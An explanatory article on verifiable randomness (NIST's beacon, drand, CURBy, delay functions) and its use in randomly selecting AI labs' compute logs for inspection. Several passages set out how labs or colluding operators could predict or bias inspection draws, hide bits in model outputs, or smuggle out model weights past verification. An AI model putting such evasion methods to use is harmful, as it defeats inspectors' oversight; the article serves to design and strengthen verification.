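NIST launched a prototype beacon in 2013 and upgraded it in 2018. Every 60 seconds it publishes a pulse containing a 512-bit value, a sequence number, the time, a signature and the hash of the previous pulse. The hashes stop NIST from quietly replacing an old pulse, because it would also have to change every later pulse, and anyone who had saved one of those would notice.

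The format also requires every pulse to include a commitment to the next random value, as NIST explains in its draft reference for beacons. Once NIST publishes the 11:59 pulse, it can't change the value it will reveal at noon.

The beacon's operator could have chosen the value a month early and sold it. It could also read the inspector's statement on Monday and, before committing to Friday's value, try candidates in private until one selected the sites it wanted. Bonneau says that centralised beacons such as NIST's have "no verifiability whatsoever". This is true of the randomness itself, but outsiders can check the signatures and the chain of hashes. *zkBeacon* proposes that operators publish cryptographic proofs that they carried out some steps correctly, but a correct calculation can still start from numbers that somebody saw early.

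The University of Chile has run a beacon called Random UChile since 2017. It follows NIST's guidelines but relies more on outside sources. Each minute's pulse mixes random numbers from the university's hardware with the latest Chilean earthquake above magnitude 2.5, about five seconds of the university's radio station, and the hash of the latest Ethereum block (Gómez, Hevia and Ortiz, 2024, *Random UChile*).

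These sources limit how early the university can know a pulse, since nobody can calculate it before the radio broadcast. If the university has also committed to its own number, it can't adjust that number after hearing the broadcast. Outsiders still have to trust the university to record the right five seconds, and they would need a byte-for-byte copy of the stream to check. There is also no new earthquake in most minutes. Gómez and colleagues were still working on a way to measure how unpredictable the sources are.

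### CURBy's physical test

The Colorado University Randomness Beacon, CURBy, offers evidence that nobody could have known its raw data in advance. It uses a Bell test, in which researchers measure the two photons of each entangled pair far apart. The results match more closely than they could if each photon had carried a fixed set of results.

Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, describe the steps:

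1. The university publishes the details of its statistical test before it has any data.
2. NIST sends the photons of each pair to two stations about 110 metres apart. Each station picks one of two measurement angles at random and records its result before even light could bring news of the other station's choice. NIST runs 15 million trials in about a minute and posts a hash of the data.
3. The university checks that the data contain at least 820 bits of unpredictability. It commits to using drand's next output, waits for it, and uses it to turn the uneven raw data into 512 almost perfectly uniform bits.

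NIST announced in June 2025 that the beacon had succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or 99.7 percent, in its first 40 days. Most of the failures came from software errors in the timing equipment. A pulse normally took about four or five minutes, but the Bell test runs for only about 17 hours a day because the equipment that keeps its detectors extremely cold has to go through a daily cycle. Someone who asks for a pulse at the wrong moment may wait seven hours. An inspector should therefore specify the pulse by request number instead of by time.

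If the data pass, even the maker of the equipment could not have known the measurements beforehand. This assumes that signals can't travel faster than light, that the stations choose their angles independently of the devices, and that the clocks, distances and recordings are accurate. A remote sceptic can't check the recordings, because someone who writes both stations' results on one computer can imitate any correlation. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) describes a beacon of this type as certifying its output "as long as the set up is trusted", and suggests that a group of verifiers could instead test the source jointly.

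NIST's hash fixes the data before drand publishes, so someone who invented the data still couldn't know or choose the final result without knowing drand's next output. An insider could wait for the result and then report a software failure, but the public record would show an unfinished request. Only 20 of 7,454 attempts failed, so a failure during an inspection draw would look suspicious.

### Chile's three applications

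Random UChile's team also worked with organisations that might use its beacon. One was the Comptroller General's office, which audits public spending in Chile and regularly selects public employees for audit, partly at random. Its method was closed, so anyone selected could complain of political persecution. Csori (2019), in *Achieving transparency in public decision making processes via verifiable Randomness*, describes a working prototype built with the office. One program uses a beacon pulse to select employees and produces a file that lets a second program check the result. The first program can also handle private data, such as the attributes that make one employee a higher audit risk than another.

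The second prototype was for choosing the citizens who staff polling stations. Local electoral boards choose them partly by lot and keep the records in books at a board member's office. People often complain about being picked several times. Franco Pino's thesis, *Elección de vocales de mesa con aleatoriedad verificable* (2019), shows how to add the beacon to the boards' existing software. It also redesigns the web pages where citizens look up whether they have to serve, so that they can check the draw there. The national Electoral Service and the board in Macul, a district of Santiago, helped and gave feedback.

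In the third application, the Chilean foundation Fundación Tribu and Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy used the beacon to help choose whom to invite to a discussion of national issues, in which about 400 people took part. On 9 December 2020 the organisers used it to draw 30,000 city blocks from the whole country and published the results. They chose the homes to invite in a second draw, which they kept private. Stanford University lists later presentations on the project to committees of Chile's Constitutional Convention.

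None of the three seems to have become routine. Gómez and colleagues had good reason to report any adoption, but in December 2024 they still called both government systems prototypes and described what the polling-station system "would" provide. They describe the assembly draw as a single event. Students built the software for both prototypes, so the obstacle was probably institutional, but Gómez and colleagues don't explain it.

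### How drand shares the work

The League of Entropy, a coalition of companies, universities and other organisations, runs drand. The League's founders include the internet company Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the University of Chile. The operators jointly hold a signing key that none of them has ever seen in full.

The straight line from the secret-sharing example, which starts at 5 and passes through 8, 11 and 14, also shows how the operators sign. The 5 is now the signing key, and any two of them can sign.

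1. *Setup.* Each operator draws a random line of its own and sends every operator one height on it. Each operator adds up the heights it receives. The sums, here 8, 11 and 14, lie on a new line that starts at the key, although nobody has calculated the key itself. The operators also publish a matching public key.
2. *Partial signatures.* The software turns the round number into another number, say 6. Each operator multiplies its share by 6 and sends out the result, which gives 48, 66 and 84.
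3. *Combination.* These results also lie on a line. Anyone with the first two can step back from 66 to 48 and then to 30, which is the key times 6. The first and third lead to 30 as well.
4. *Output.* Anyone can check the full signature against the public key. Its hash is the random value.

In this toy version, dividing 48 by 6 would reveal a share. drand multiplies points on an elliptic curve instead, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse that. Each round has only one valid signature, so the operators can't choose the output. The signature is also the same whichever operators respond, so one operator can't change the seed by staying silent, as a last revealer can.

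Every quarter the operators *reshare* the key, which lets members join or leave. In the toy version, they switch to a steeper line that still starts at 5 but passes through 12, 19 and 26. The public key stays the same. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, so a hacker who stole too few shares before the change has to start again.

Two old shares, however, still lead to 5. Anyone who has collected enough shares from a single period keeps the key, however often the operators reshare. Former members who kept shares they should have deleted could therefore pool them and compute today's outputs. The key for quicknet, drand's three-second network, dates from the network's launch in August 2023 (drand, 2023). The older 30-second network started after a key ceremony in July 2020, according to Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade*. Only generating a new key would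 shut out someone who already had the old one.

### How many operators would have to collude?

In March 2025 Bonneau counted 20 operators, 11 of whom had to sign. This is the most recent exact threshold available, and it may have changed. Randamu (2025), a company that maintains drand, announced another member that July. drand's *Join us as a partner!*, an undated page, mentions 15 organisations, while League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* says there are more than twenty. Its directory has 24 entries, but these can include organisations that only pass on the outputs. The threshold must be more than half, so 15 operators would need at least 8 signers and 24 would need at least 13. Users have to take the threshold on trust, because a finished signature doesn't show how many people had to cooperate to make it.

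With 20 operators and a threshold of 11, colluders could do the following:

| Colluding operators | Steer an output | Predict outputs | Block outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | No | No | Only by also knocking others offline |
| 10 | No | No | Yes |
| 11 or more | No | Yes, all of them | Yes |

A smaller group can gain a brief advantage by attacking the others' connections. If one dishonest operator knocks nine honest ones offline, the ten still online can't produce an output without the dishonest operator's signature. drand's *Security Model* warns that such an attacker can collect the other signatures, see the output first and decide when to release it. The attacker still can't change the output.

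### Prediction without a trace

On quicknet, the message to be signed depends only on the round number, so eleven colluders could sign any future round early and, for example, compute Friday's seed on Monday. A weekly inspection needs only 52 signatures a year, and they could sell these to a lab one at a time without handing over the key.

Nobody else would notice, because the colluding operators would publish the same values at the same times as honest ones. Someone who cheats in a commit-reveal scheme, by contrast, has to leave a number unopened in public. Evidence of the collusion would have to come from elsewhere, such as a colluder's confession or lab records that are unusually tidy on inspection days.

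A lab with a 5 percent chance of inspection each week would still receive two or three visits a year, but it would know in which weeks to behave. To avoid a $100 million sanction, the lab could pay eleven operators $1 million each and still save $89 million. But it would have to approach eleven organisations, any of which could report it. On Ethereum it may need to bribe only one proposer, for much less money.

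drand's threat model points out that even a colluding threshold can't bias the beacon. It could still bias a draw, if the colluders include someone who can alter the list or the statement. In NoCherry, for example, the sample depends on both the drand output and the hash of the list. An organisation that knew the output early could keep changing its salts until the sample missed every bad item. With 50 bad items among 1,000 and a sample of 100, an honest draw misses them all only 0.45 percent of the time, but the organisation would need only about 220 tries. A lab that supplies a list of its deployments could do the same by making small changes to the entries.

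The remedy NIST suggests for a dishonest beacon also works against a dishonest committee. The inspector commits to a secret number in the original statement and mixes it into the seed once the beacon's output appears. The lab and eleven operators can't compute that seed without help from the inspector's office. The inspector can also keep the selection private until the visit. An inspector who dislikes the result might refuse to reveal the secret, but outsiders would see the refusal. If the inspector joined the eleven operators, they could steer the draw by trying different secrets before the inspector commits to one.

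The inspector could also combine two beacons by naming a drand round at 11:59:30 and the value that NIST commits to at 11:59 and reveals at noon. NIST can't choose its value after seeing drand's, and drand's operators don't know what NIST has committed to. Predicting the seed would then take both NIST and eleven drand operators. NIST would be the last revealer, though, and could skip the noon pulse if it disliked the result. Adding CURBy or Random UChile gives less independence than it seems to, because CURBy uses drand and the University of Chile helped found the League.

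### Outages, money and membership

Ten of the 20 operators could stop drand by refusing to sign, and so could an attacker who knocked ten of them offline. drand reports that its test network once stopped producing randomness before a ceremony to move to new software. An outage need not change the result of a draw, because the operators can sign the missing round when they return and its value will be the same. The inspector's rule should therefore be to wait for that round. If the rule allows a switch to another round or beacon after an hour, colluders who know the original output can block it whenever they would prefer a new random draw.

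A permanent shutdown would be harder to handle. Part of drand's money comes from Filecoin, a data-storage blockchain that needs the beacon to produce its own blocks. In August, Filecoin (2026) announced $31,000 for drand's public relays and quarterly resharing until the end of December. An earlier Filecoin grant provided $120,000 for operation and maintenance. These are small sums for a service that might determine which AI labs are inspected, and Filecoin has no particular reason to pay for what inspectors need.

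It is also hard to tell who is responsible for drand. Randamu calls itself the steward, while Threshold Association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* gives that role to a Swiss association in Zug. Whoever controls the software could be as dangerous as a threshold of colluding operators, because a malicious update might copy the key shares of every operator that installed it.

The League of Entropy's members evaluate and vote on new members every quarter, according to drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021). A group that wanted to predict the beacon could try to get friendly organisations admitted one at a time. Governments might also put pressure on members. Of the 24 entries in the League's directory, 14 list the United States or Switzerland, so authorities in those two countries could perhaps reach a threshold if enough of those organisations run signing nodes.

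A civil-society group that distrusted the League could apply to join it. Its membership would make a colluding majority slightly harder to assemble, but its honesty alone could not protect a draw, because any eleven of the other operators could compute the outputs without the group.

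## Delay functions, for when most contributors may collude

The last contributor to a commit-reveal draw can work out the seed before deciding whether to reveal its number, because combining the numbers takes almost no time. A delay function prevents this by making the calculation slow for everyone. Suppose contributions close at noon and computing the seed from them takes until evening. A lab that submits a number at 11:59 can't tell which site the number will select, so it has no reason to prefer one number to another.

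### Unicorn

*A random zoo* (Lenstra and Wesolowski, 2015) uses this idea in a draw called Unicorn. Until a deadline, anyone may publish a number. The organiser then hashes all the numbers together and puts the hash through a delay function, whose output is the seed. Contributors publish their numbers openly from the start, so they have nothing to withhold later.

The two presented Unicorn at a NIST workshop in May 2016. Their slides, *Trust, and Public Entropy*, suggest collecting contributions from tweets with a particular hashtag and adding news, weather data and share prices. They designed Unicorn for a "sceptical citizen" who may believe that lotteries are rigged and that everyone else in the world is conspiring.

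Suppose this citizen tosses a coin 256 times and posts the result at 11:55. The hash of the full list depends on her number, so nobody could have started the slow calculation before then. If the calculation takes more than five minutes on even the fastest machine, nobody knows the seed when the list closes at noon. The other contributors can choose among as many numbers as they like, but they can't find out in time which seed any of them would produce. After noon the list can't change, so the seed can't either. The citizen only has to check that her number is on the list and that the organiser did the calculation correctly.

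She must not post too early, though. If she posts on Monday for a Friday deadline and the calculation takes an hour, a lab with a thousand machines can test thousands of numbers and submit the one that gives it the best result. The delay has to be longer than the time between the last honest contribution and the deadline.

*CIP 0161*, a proposal for the Cardano blockchain, has the more modest aim of making grinding harder but not impossible. Anyone trying to manipulate the seed would have to repeat a long computation for every attempt.

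### Repeated squaring

Hashing a value millions of times would also cause a delay, but a checker would have to repeat all the work. A *verifiable delay function* comes with a short proof that anyone can check quickly. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch's *A Survey of Two Verifiable Delay Functions Using Proof of Exponentiation* explains two that rely on repeated squaring.

In a toy version, the organiser starts with 3, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by 253, and repeats. Ten squarings give

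9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71, 234, 108, 26.

Each step uses the result of the one before, so adding a second computer wouldn't speed up the work. The ten squarings raise 3 to the power 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. A real version might use about a billion squarings and a modulus (the number to divide by) of more than 600 digits.

To convince others that 26 is right, the organiser can use a proof from Wesolowski (2019), *Efficient Verifiable Delay Functions*. A checker picks a random prime number, say 7. Dividing 1,024 by 7 gives 146 with remainder 2, so

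3<sup>1024</sup> = (3<sup>146</sup>)<sup>7</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup>.

The organiser sends 3<sup>146</sup>, which leaves a remainder of 234. The checker raises 234 to the seventh power, which leaves 31, and multiplies by 9 to get 279, which leaves 26. Even for a billion squarings, the checker needs only about 30 multiplications to find the remainder in the exponent, plus two short calculations with the large modulus. To get a wrong answer accepted, the organiser would have to find a seventh root of the error. Cryptographers believe finding such a root is infeasible when the prime is large and random and nobody knows the modulus's factors.

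In practice the organiser uses a hash to pick the prime, and so can publish the proof without waiting for a checker to choose it. Boneh and colleagues warn that the prime must then come from a much larger set, because a cheat can search in private for a favourable one. They describe an attack on versions that use too small a set.

In Pietrzak (2019), the organiser instead discloses the halfway value, here 31. This splits the claim about ten squarings into two claims about five. The checker uses a random number to merge these into one claim, then halves it again. For a billion squarings, this proof contains about 30 numbers instead of one, but computing it adds very little to the delay.

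### Bicorn: slow only when someone stays silent

Unicorn needs the slow calculation for every draw. Choi, Arun and colleagues, in *Bicorn*, avoid it when all the contributors open their commitments.

In the toy version, everyone knows beforehand that squaring 3 ten times leaves 26. The lab picks the secret 2 and publishes 3<sup>2</sup> = 9. A civil-society group picks 5 and publishes 3<sup>5</sup> = 243. If both reveal their secrets, anyone can raise 26 to the power 2 + 5, which leaves the seed, 71. If the lab stays silent, anyone can multiply 9 by 243, which leaves 163, and square that ten times, which also leaves 71. This slow calculation is needed only once, however many contributors stay silent.

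In this basic version, the last contributor to publish could pick a value whose slow result it already knows, then submit whatever number makes the product equal that value, cancelling out the other contributions. Bicorn can prevent this by requiring each contributor to prove that it knows the secret behind its number, or to publish a hash of the number in an earlier round. A cheaper variant raises each number to a power that depends on all the others. Choi and colleagues estimate that this variant costs a contributor about $6 on Ethereum when ether is worth $1,000.

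A lab can still gain an advantage by not opening its commitment. If everyone else opens theirs, the lab can compute the seed immediately, while the public has to wait for the slow calculation. The lab can't change the result, but it can use the time to tidy its site. Choi and colleagues think any design with a fast route has this problem, and advise treating the seed as known to cheaters from the moment commitments close. A lottery can cope by closing bets earlier. Unicorn suits inspections better because it has no fast route, and an inspector who draws once a quarter can wait for the slow one.

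### Cornucopia: a million contributors

*Cornucopia* (Christ, Choi and Bonneau, 2024) adapts Unicorn for very large numbers of people, such as everyone who buys a lottery ticket. A coordinator collects the contributions and publishes only their Merkle root, which is the input to the delay function. Each contributor receives a proof that the root includes their number. With a million contributors, the proof is 640 bytes.

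Other short values can replace a Merkle root, but some let a coordinator cheat. One alternative represents a list by raising a number to powers, and a contributor checks a proof by raising it to a power and comparing the result with the published value. Since 1 to any power is 1, a coordinator could compute the seed for 1 long in advance, publish 1, and falsely prove to everyone that their contribution was included. Checkers therefore have to reject 1. Christ and colleagues prove that Merkle roots don't have this weakness.

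The coordinator can also leave out contributors, who would notice but might struggle to prove that they had submitted a number on time. Christ and colleagues suggest using several coordinators and computing the seed from all their roots, so that one honest contribution accepted by one honest coordinator is enough.

Someone who didn't contribute can't tell whether any honest person did. For these onlookers, Christ and colleagues propose notaries, such as charities or government bodies, that contribute regularly and sign the root after checking that it includes their number. An onlooker needs to trust only one of them. Rival labs and foreign governments could also be notaries in a draw for AI inspections. In a very large draw, everyone might leave the effort of contributing honestly to somebody else.

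### How a delay avoids Cleve's limit

A cheat in Cleve's proof biases a coin toss by quitting, and must first work out what result the others would reach alone. The proof assumes the cheat has time to do any calculation the honest parties can do. With a delay function, the honest parties can still calculate the result, but the cheat must decide whether to quit before anyone can finish calculating it, so the theorem, though still true, doesn't apply.

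Bonneau, Bünz, Christ and Efron showed at Eurocrypt 2025 that any fair coin toss that works with a dishonest majority implies a delay function, so there is no other way around the limit. Roughly, honest parties must be able to calculate the result after somebody quits, but the quitter must not be able to do the same calculation in time to decide whether to quit. This requires a delay function, which is a calculation that everyone can finish eventually but nobody can finish quickly.

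In *Fair Multiparty Coin Tossing from Minimal Assumptions*, Ball, Christ and colleagues (2026) proved the converse, that delay functions are enough for a fair toss even if all parties but one are corrupt. Earlier designs also needed assumptions that nobody knows how to satisfy without idealised components. An inspector who can't count on an honest majority therefore has to wait for the seed, deter cheats with penalties or accept some bias.

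### Faster hardware and shortcuts

In 1999 Rivest published a puzzle that required about 80 trillion squarings and was meant to last 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after three and a half years on an ordinary processor. Another team used a reprogrammable chip and solved it in about two months, roughly 20 times as fast. A custom chip could be even faster, and its owner could keep it secret.

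A mathematical shortcut would be worse. MinRoot, a delay function proposed in 2022, uses a different calculation from repeated squaring. Researchers soon found that many processors working in parallel could speed up MinRoot, and AI labs own more parallel hardware than almost anyone. Boneh and colleagues cite a proof that speeding up repeated squaring is as hard as factoring the modulus, but the proof covers only methods that use general arithmetic and ignore how a computer represents the numbers.

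Anyone who knows the factors of the modulus can skip the delay. The toy modulus, 253, is 11 × 23, and the powers of 3 repeat every 10 × 22 = 220 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 220 leaves a remainder of 144, so 3<sup>144</sup> gives the same answer as 3<sup>1024</sup>. This shortcut takes seven squarings, and would never take more than seven even if everyone else had to do a billion. So the person who generates the modulus must not learn its factors. Several parties can generate it jointly so that none of them learns the factors, or the organiser can use a *class group*, a mathematical structure that needs no secret factors. Christ and colleagues note that class groups are slower and that their safe sizes are less well understood.

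The factors of the modulus also have to stay unknown. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit RSA number (a product of two large primes). By the standard formula for the best public method, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes only about 200 times as much work. The labs that could be selected for inspection have far more computing power than those researchers used, so a modulus of 1,024 bits or less is unsafe.

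Bicorn's test version used a 2,048-bit modulus. By the same formula, factoring a modulus of that size takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one, which puts it out of reach of that method. But anyone who secretly factored the modulus could skip the delay in every later draw, so 3,072 bits is a better choice for a modulus that will stay in use for years. Christ and colleagues give that size for the usual long-term security level.

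A large quantum computer could factor the modulus and break class groups. It couldn't change a draw that had already finished, so an inspector would only need to switch to another delay function before such a machine existed, perhaps to repeated hashing with a more elaborate proof.

### A delay for a quarterly inspection

Suppose an inspector draws one site each quarter. Contributions open at 12:00 and close at 12:10, and the organiser must publish the list by 12:15. Independent servers record when the list appears, as in NoCherry, so the organiser can't hold it open for an accomplice. Even if the only honest contributor posts at 12:00, a cheat has just 15 minutes to test numbers.

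If secret hardware might be 100 times as fast as the organiser's ordinary processor, the calculation must take that processor at least 100 × 15 minutes, or 25 hours. Rounding up to 30 hours raises the margin to 120 times, which is six times the lead the reprogrammable chip had in 2019. At 300,000 squarings a second, the processor would do 32.4 billion squarings in 30 hours.

| Speed of the cheat's machine, compared with the organiser's | Time to compute one seed | Could the cheat choose a seed? |
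|---|---|---|
| The same | 30 hours | No |
| 20 times as fast | 90 minutes | No |
| 100 times as fast | 18 minutes | No |
| 1,000 times as fast | Under 2 minutes | Yes |

The contribution period has to be short because a longer period requires a longer delay. If the inspector accepted contributions for a whole day, the same margin would require a 120-day calculation, which is longer than the quarter.

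A delay that prevents bias can still let a lab predict the selection. A lab with a machine 100 times as fast would know the chosen site by 12:33, more than a day before everyone else. The organiser can shorten this warning by buying fast hardware too. A machine 20 times as fast as the ordinary processor would finish the 32.4 billion squarings in 90 minutes. The inspector could also commit to a secret number beforehand and mix it in, as with a dishonest beacon.

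A threshold beacon offers some protection if the delay fails. The organiser can hash the list together with a drand output due at 12:16 before starting the slow calculation. A lab that had secretly factored the modulus would then also need a threshold of drand's operators to help it steer the seed.

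## Selecting compute logs and deployments for inspection

Suppose a lab runs 100,000 AI chips in one data centre and tells an inspector that the chips only answer customers' questions. The inspector can't watch every chip. But if equipment on the data centre's cables keeps a tamper-proof record of everything that goes in and out, the inspector can pick entries at random and make the lab show what computation produced them.

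Several designs from 2026 work this way. The fullest account is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working draft written with two rival governments in mind. Cankaya assumes an operator that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it. Random checks suit that kind of operator because a single bad record can expose the whole scheme.

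### Recording what goes in and out

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that taps every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic, including customers' questions and the model's answers, and sends the hashes to the inspector. The lab keeps the traffic itself but can no longer alter it unnoticed.

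Neither side has to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibres, gives the lab a copy of every signal the inspector receives. The lab recomputes the hashes to confirm that nothing else left the building.

Each hash covers a fixed number of packets, regardless of where one answer ends and the next begins. If a hash covers 150 packets and the lab sends an answer of 120 packets followed by one of 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 packets of the second. To account for that hash later, the lab has to produce both answers, so it keeps an index.

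Hashing packets in larger groups takes less storage but more recomputation. If the groups are very small, their contents can be guessed from the hashes, as social security numbers can. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and picks each from a list of about 200,000, so if all but one token in a packet is predictable, finding that token from the packet's hash would take at most about 200,000 tries. Grouping 100 packets makes guessing infeasible.

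Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, under 1 percent of the data centre's cost. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the outside cables cost less than 0.01 percent of what the data centre does.

These taps don't capture work that stays inside the building. A lab could still train a forbidden model there, but it would have to get the results out past the taps. To check training itself, the inspector would need either a perimeter around the whole cluster or more taps on the much busier cables between the chips. Guards and sensors would also have to rule out other routes for getting data out, such as radio signals and power lines.

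### Tossing a coin with an opponent

Internet packets contain fields that the sender can fill freely, such as the port number. A customer working with the lab could use port 5000 to mean 0 and port 5001 to mean 1. At 1,000 requests a second, the customer could smuggle in about 10 megabytes a day. The device therefore overwrites such fields with random values. But if the lab or the inspector alone supplied those values, that party could hide messages in them.

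Cankaya and colleagues have the two sides generate the random values together. Each side commits to a list of random numbers, then both reveal their lists, and the device uses the XOR of the two lists. Both sides then watch the traffic to check that the device uses the resulting values in order.

These coin flips only fill in packets, and the inspector alone decides which hashes to check. But the lab and the inspector could also choose records by coin flip, the way Ann and Ben tossed a coin by telephone. Once the inspector has the day's hashes, the lab commits to a secret number. The inspector replies with its own number, and the lab opens its commitment. The hash of the two numbers is the seed for choosing the records.

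The lab goes last, so it could refuse to open when the seed selects a bad record. Since only the lab can refuse at this step, and only it gains from refusing, the rule can count a refusal as a failed inspection.

### Opening the records and repeating the work

The lab doesn't send the chosen records to the inspector. It feeds them into a protected facility, perhaps three racks of computers inside its own data centre, with no connection to the outside except a few monitored links. Cankaya describes what happens there:

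1. The inspector sends the chosen hashes in through a one-way link.
2. The lab supplies the matching traffic and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
3. At least three small clusters receive both. The lab trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks the traffic against the hashes.
4. Each cluster reruns the computation and screens it, for example to confirm that the model is on an approved list.
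5. The clusters compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves the facility and both sides see it.

If the lab can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails outright. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because the lab may have lied about its settings or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree, the facility releases no verdict. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate such cases. The agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every glitch as cheating, but labs would have little reason to fear inspection if they could always blame a mismatch on faulty equipment.

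To rerun a large model, the inspector needs fast AI chips, which are too complicated for anyone to trust fully. Cankaya proposes giving these chips only the inputs and having a much simpler computer compare their output with the lab's claimed output. Because the chips don't receive the claimed output, a rigged chip can't use it to fake a match.

Rounding causes another difficulty. AI chips keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order depends partly on how many requests the chip is handling at once. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that widely used software gives exactly repeatable results if the lab logs details such as the number of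 requests.

Exact repetition matters because any remaining uncertainty lets the lab hide messages in the output. If two words would both pass the check, choosing between them conveys one bit. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that approximate checks let a lab hide about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 busy chips, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

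*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes limiting this leftover room. A device the inspector controls commits to the encrypted traffic. The lab must then show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly selected output well. The better the prediction, the less the output can reveal about undeclared work. The lab can recompute inside an enclosure the inspector controls, or the inspector can recompute inside one the lab controls. A third option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it.

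### What people have built

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the people working on this technology as a small group of engineers. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* mentions two of the companies involved, Amodo and Lucid Computing. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of chips. Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

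Two systems for commercial customers are more developed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which lets a customer check that a cloud company fine-tuned a model as agreed. The company commits to intermediate results, and a secure part of a processor later recomputes the blocks that the customer picks. AFTUNE slowed the fine-tuning of two language models by 11 to 36 percent. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for companies that sell access to models, which reduces their normal speed by about 1 percent or less.

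| Part of the inspection | Status |
|---|---|
| Network taps | On the market; the stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt |
| The gateway device of Cankaya and colleagues | A design, with a software simulation far too slow for real traffic |
| Cankaya's protected facility | A working draft |
| Exact recomputation | A proof of concept that nobody has yet optimised for speed |
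| Limiting unexplained output | An architecture and a plan for a prototype |
| Taps and recomputation together | Amodo's pilot, under construction |
| Checks on fine-tuning and on paid access | Working research systems |

Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, still considered the tools unready at the start of December.

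### How many records to check

If a share *b* of the records is bad and every check on a bad record exposes it, then *n* random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad record, the inspector needs to check 299 records if 1 percent are bad and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. The number of checks needed is about three divided by *b*, the fraction of records that are bad.

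The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of records, unless the list is short. If 10 of 1,000 records are bad, an inspector needs about 260 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A very long list with the same share of bad records would take 299. The short list takes fewer because each good record the inspector eliminates raises the share of bad ones among the rest. But 3,000 checks reveal as much about a billion records as about a million, so checks that need a lot of computation become practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could produce about 11,000 zero-knowledge proofs a day for a fairly small language model. If all of them passed, the inspector would have checked only one request in 1.6 million, but could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times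 as many chips for the same number of proofs.

Dividing a fixed number of checks among several labs weakens the inspection of each one. An inspector who spreads 3,000 checks evenly over ten labs makes 300 at each. If 0.1 percent of one lab's records are bad, those 300 checks have only a 26 percent chance of finding any of them.

Random sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If one answer in a million helped a customer build a weapon, a random check of 3,000 answers would have a 0.3 percent chance of finding one. Jin and colleagues point out that an attacker's best plan is to tamper with as few blocks as possible. In their example, a customer who checks 10 of 1,000 blocks has a 65 percent chance of catching a provider that tampered with 100. That chance would fall to 1 percent if the provider needed to tamper with only one.

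An inspector also has to decide what counts as one entry. A lab might run 9,999 jobs of one chip-hour each and one forbidden job of 10,000 chip-hours. If the rule selects jobs, 300 checks find the forbidden one only 3 percent of the time. If the rule selects chip-hours and the inspector examines the job each belongs to, five checks find it 97 percent of the time, because it accounts for half the hours. Financial auditors do something similar when they sample dollars instead of invoices.

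Sampling by chip-hours gives the lab a reason to overstate how long its harmless jobs took, so that it can hide the time spent on work that isn't on the list. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several ways to do this. A lab could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or declare answers that it could have predicted with a calculation that used less compute. They think the hardest trick to catch is submitting a program that includes useless calculations the lab never ran.

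If a lab's declared jobs used nearly all its chip-hours, an inspector who can confirm those hours can also show that too few remained for a large secret training run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their work in chip-hours and argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a lab with 100,000 chips, an error of 6 percent of the total would equal 6,000 chips working full-time.

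### Tests that miss most cheating

In the schemes described so far, checking a bad record always exposes it. Guo and colleagues had to use a much weaker test to look for companies that secretly serve a cheaper model than the customer paid for, or run the right one at lower numerical precision to save money. With each response, the company commits to numbers the model computed while generating it. If the auditor asks, the company must prove how far those numbers are from what the promised model would have produced.

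When the company had swapped in a smaller model, the test caught 42 to 99 percent of bad answers. When it had only lowered the precision, the test caught between 1.3 and 10.3 percent. If a test catches a share *d* of bad records, the chance of at least one detection becomes

1 − (1 − *bd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Guo and colleagues give the example of a company that cheats on 10 percent of its answers and a test that catches 1 percent of those. Each check then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the company, the same chance a perfect test would have if 0.1 percent of answers were bad.

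| Share of bad records | Share of bad records the test catches | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 10% | 42% | 70 |
| 10% | 1% | 2,995 |
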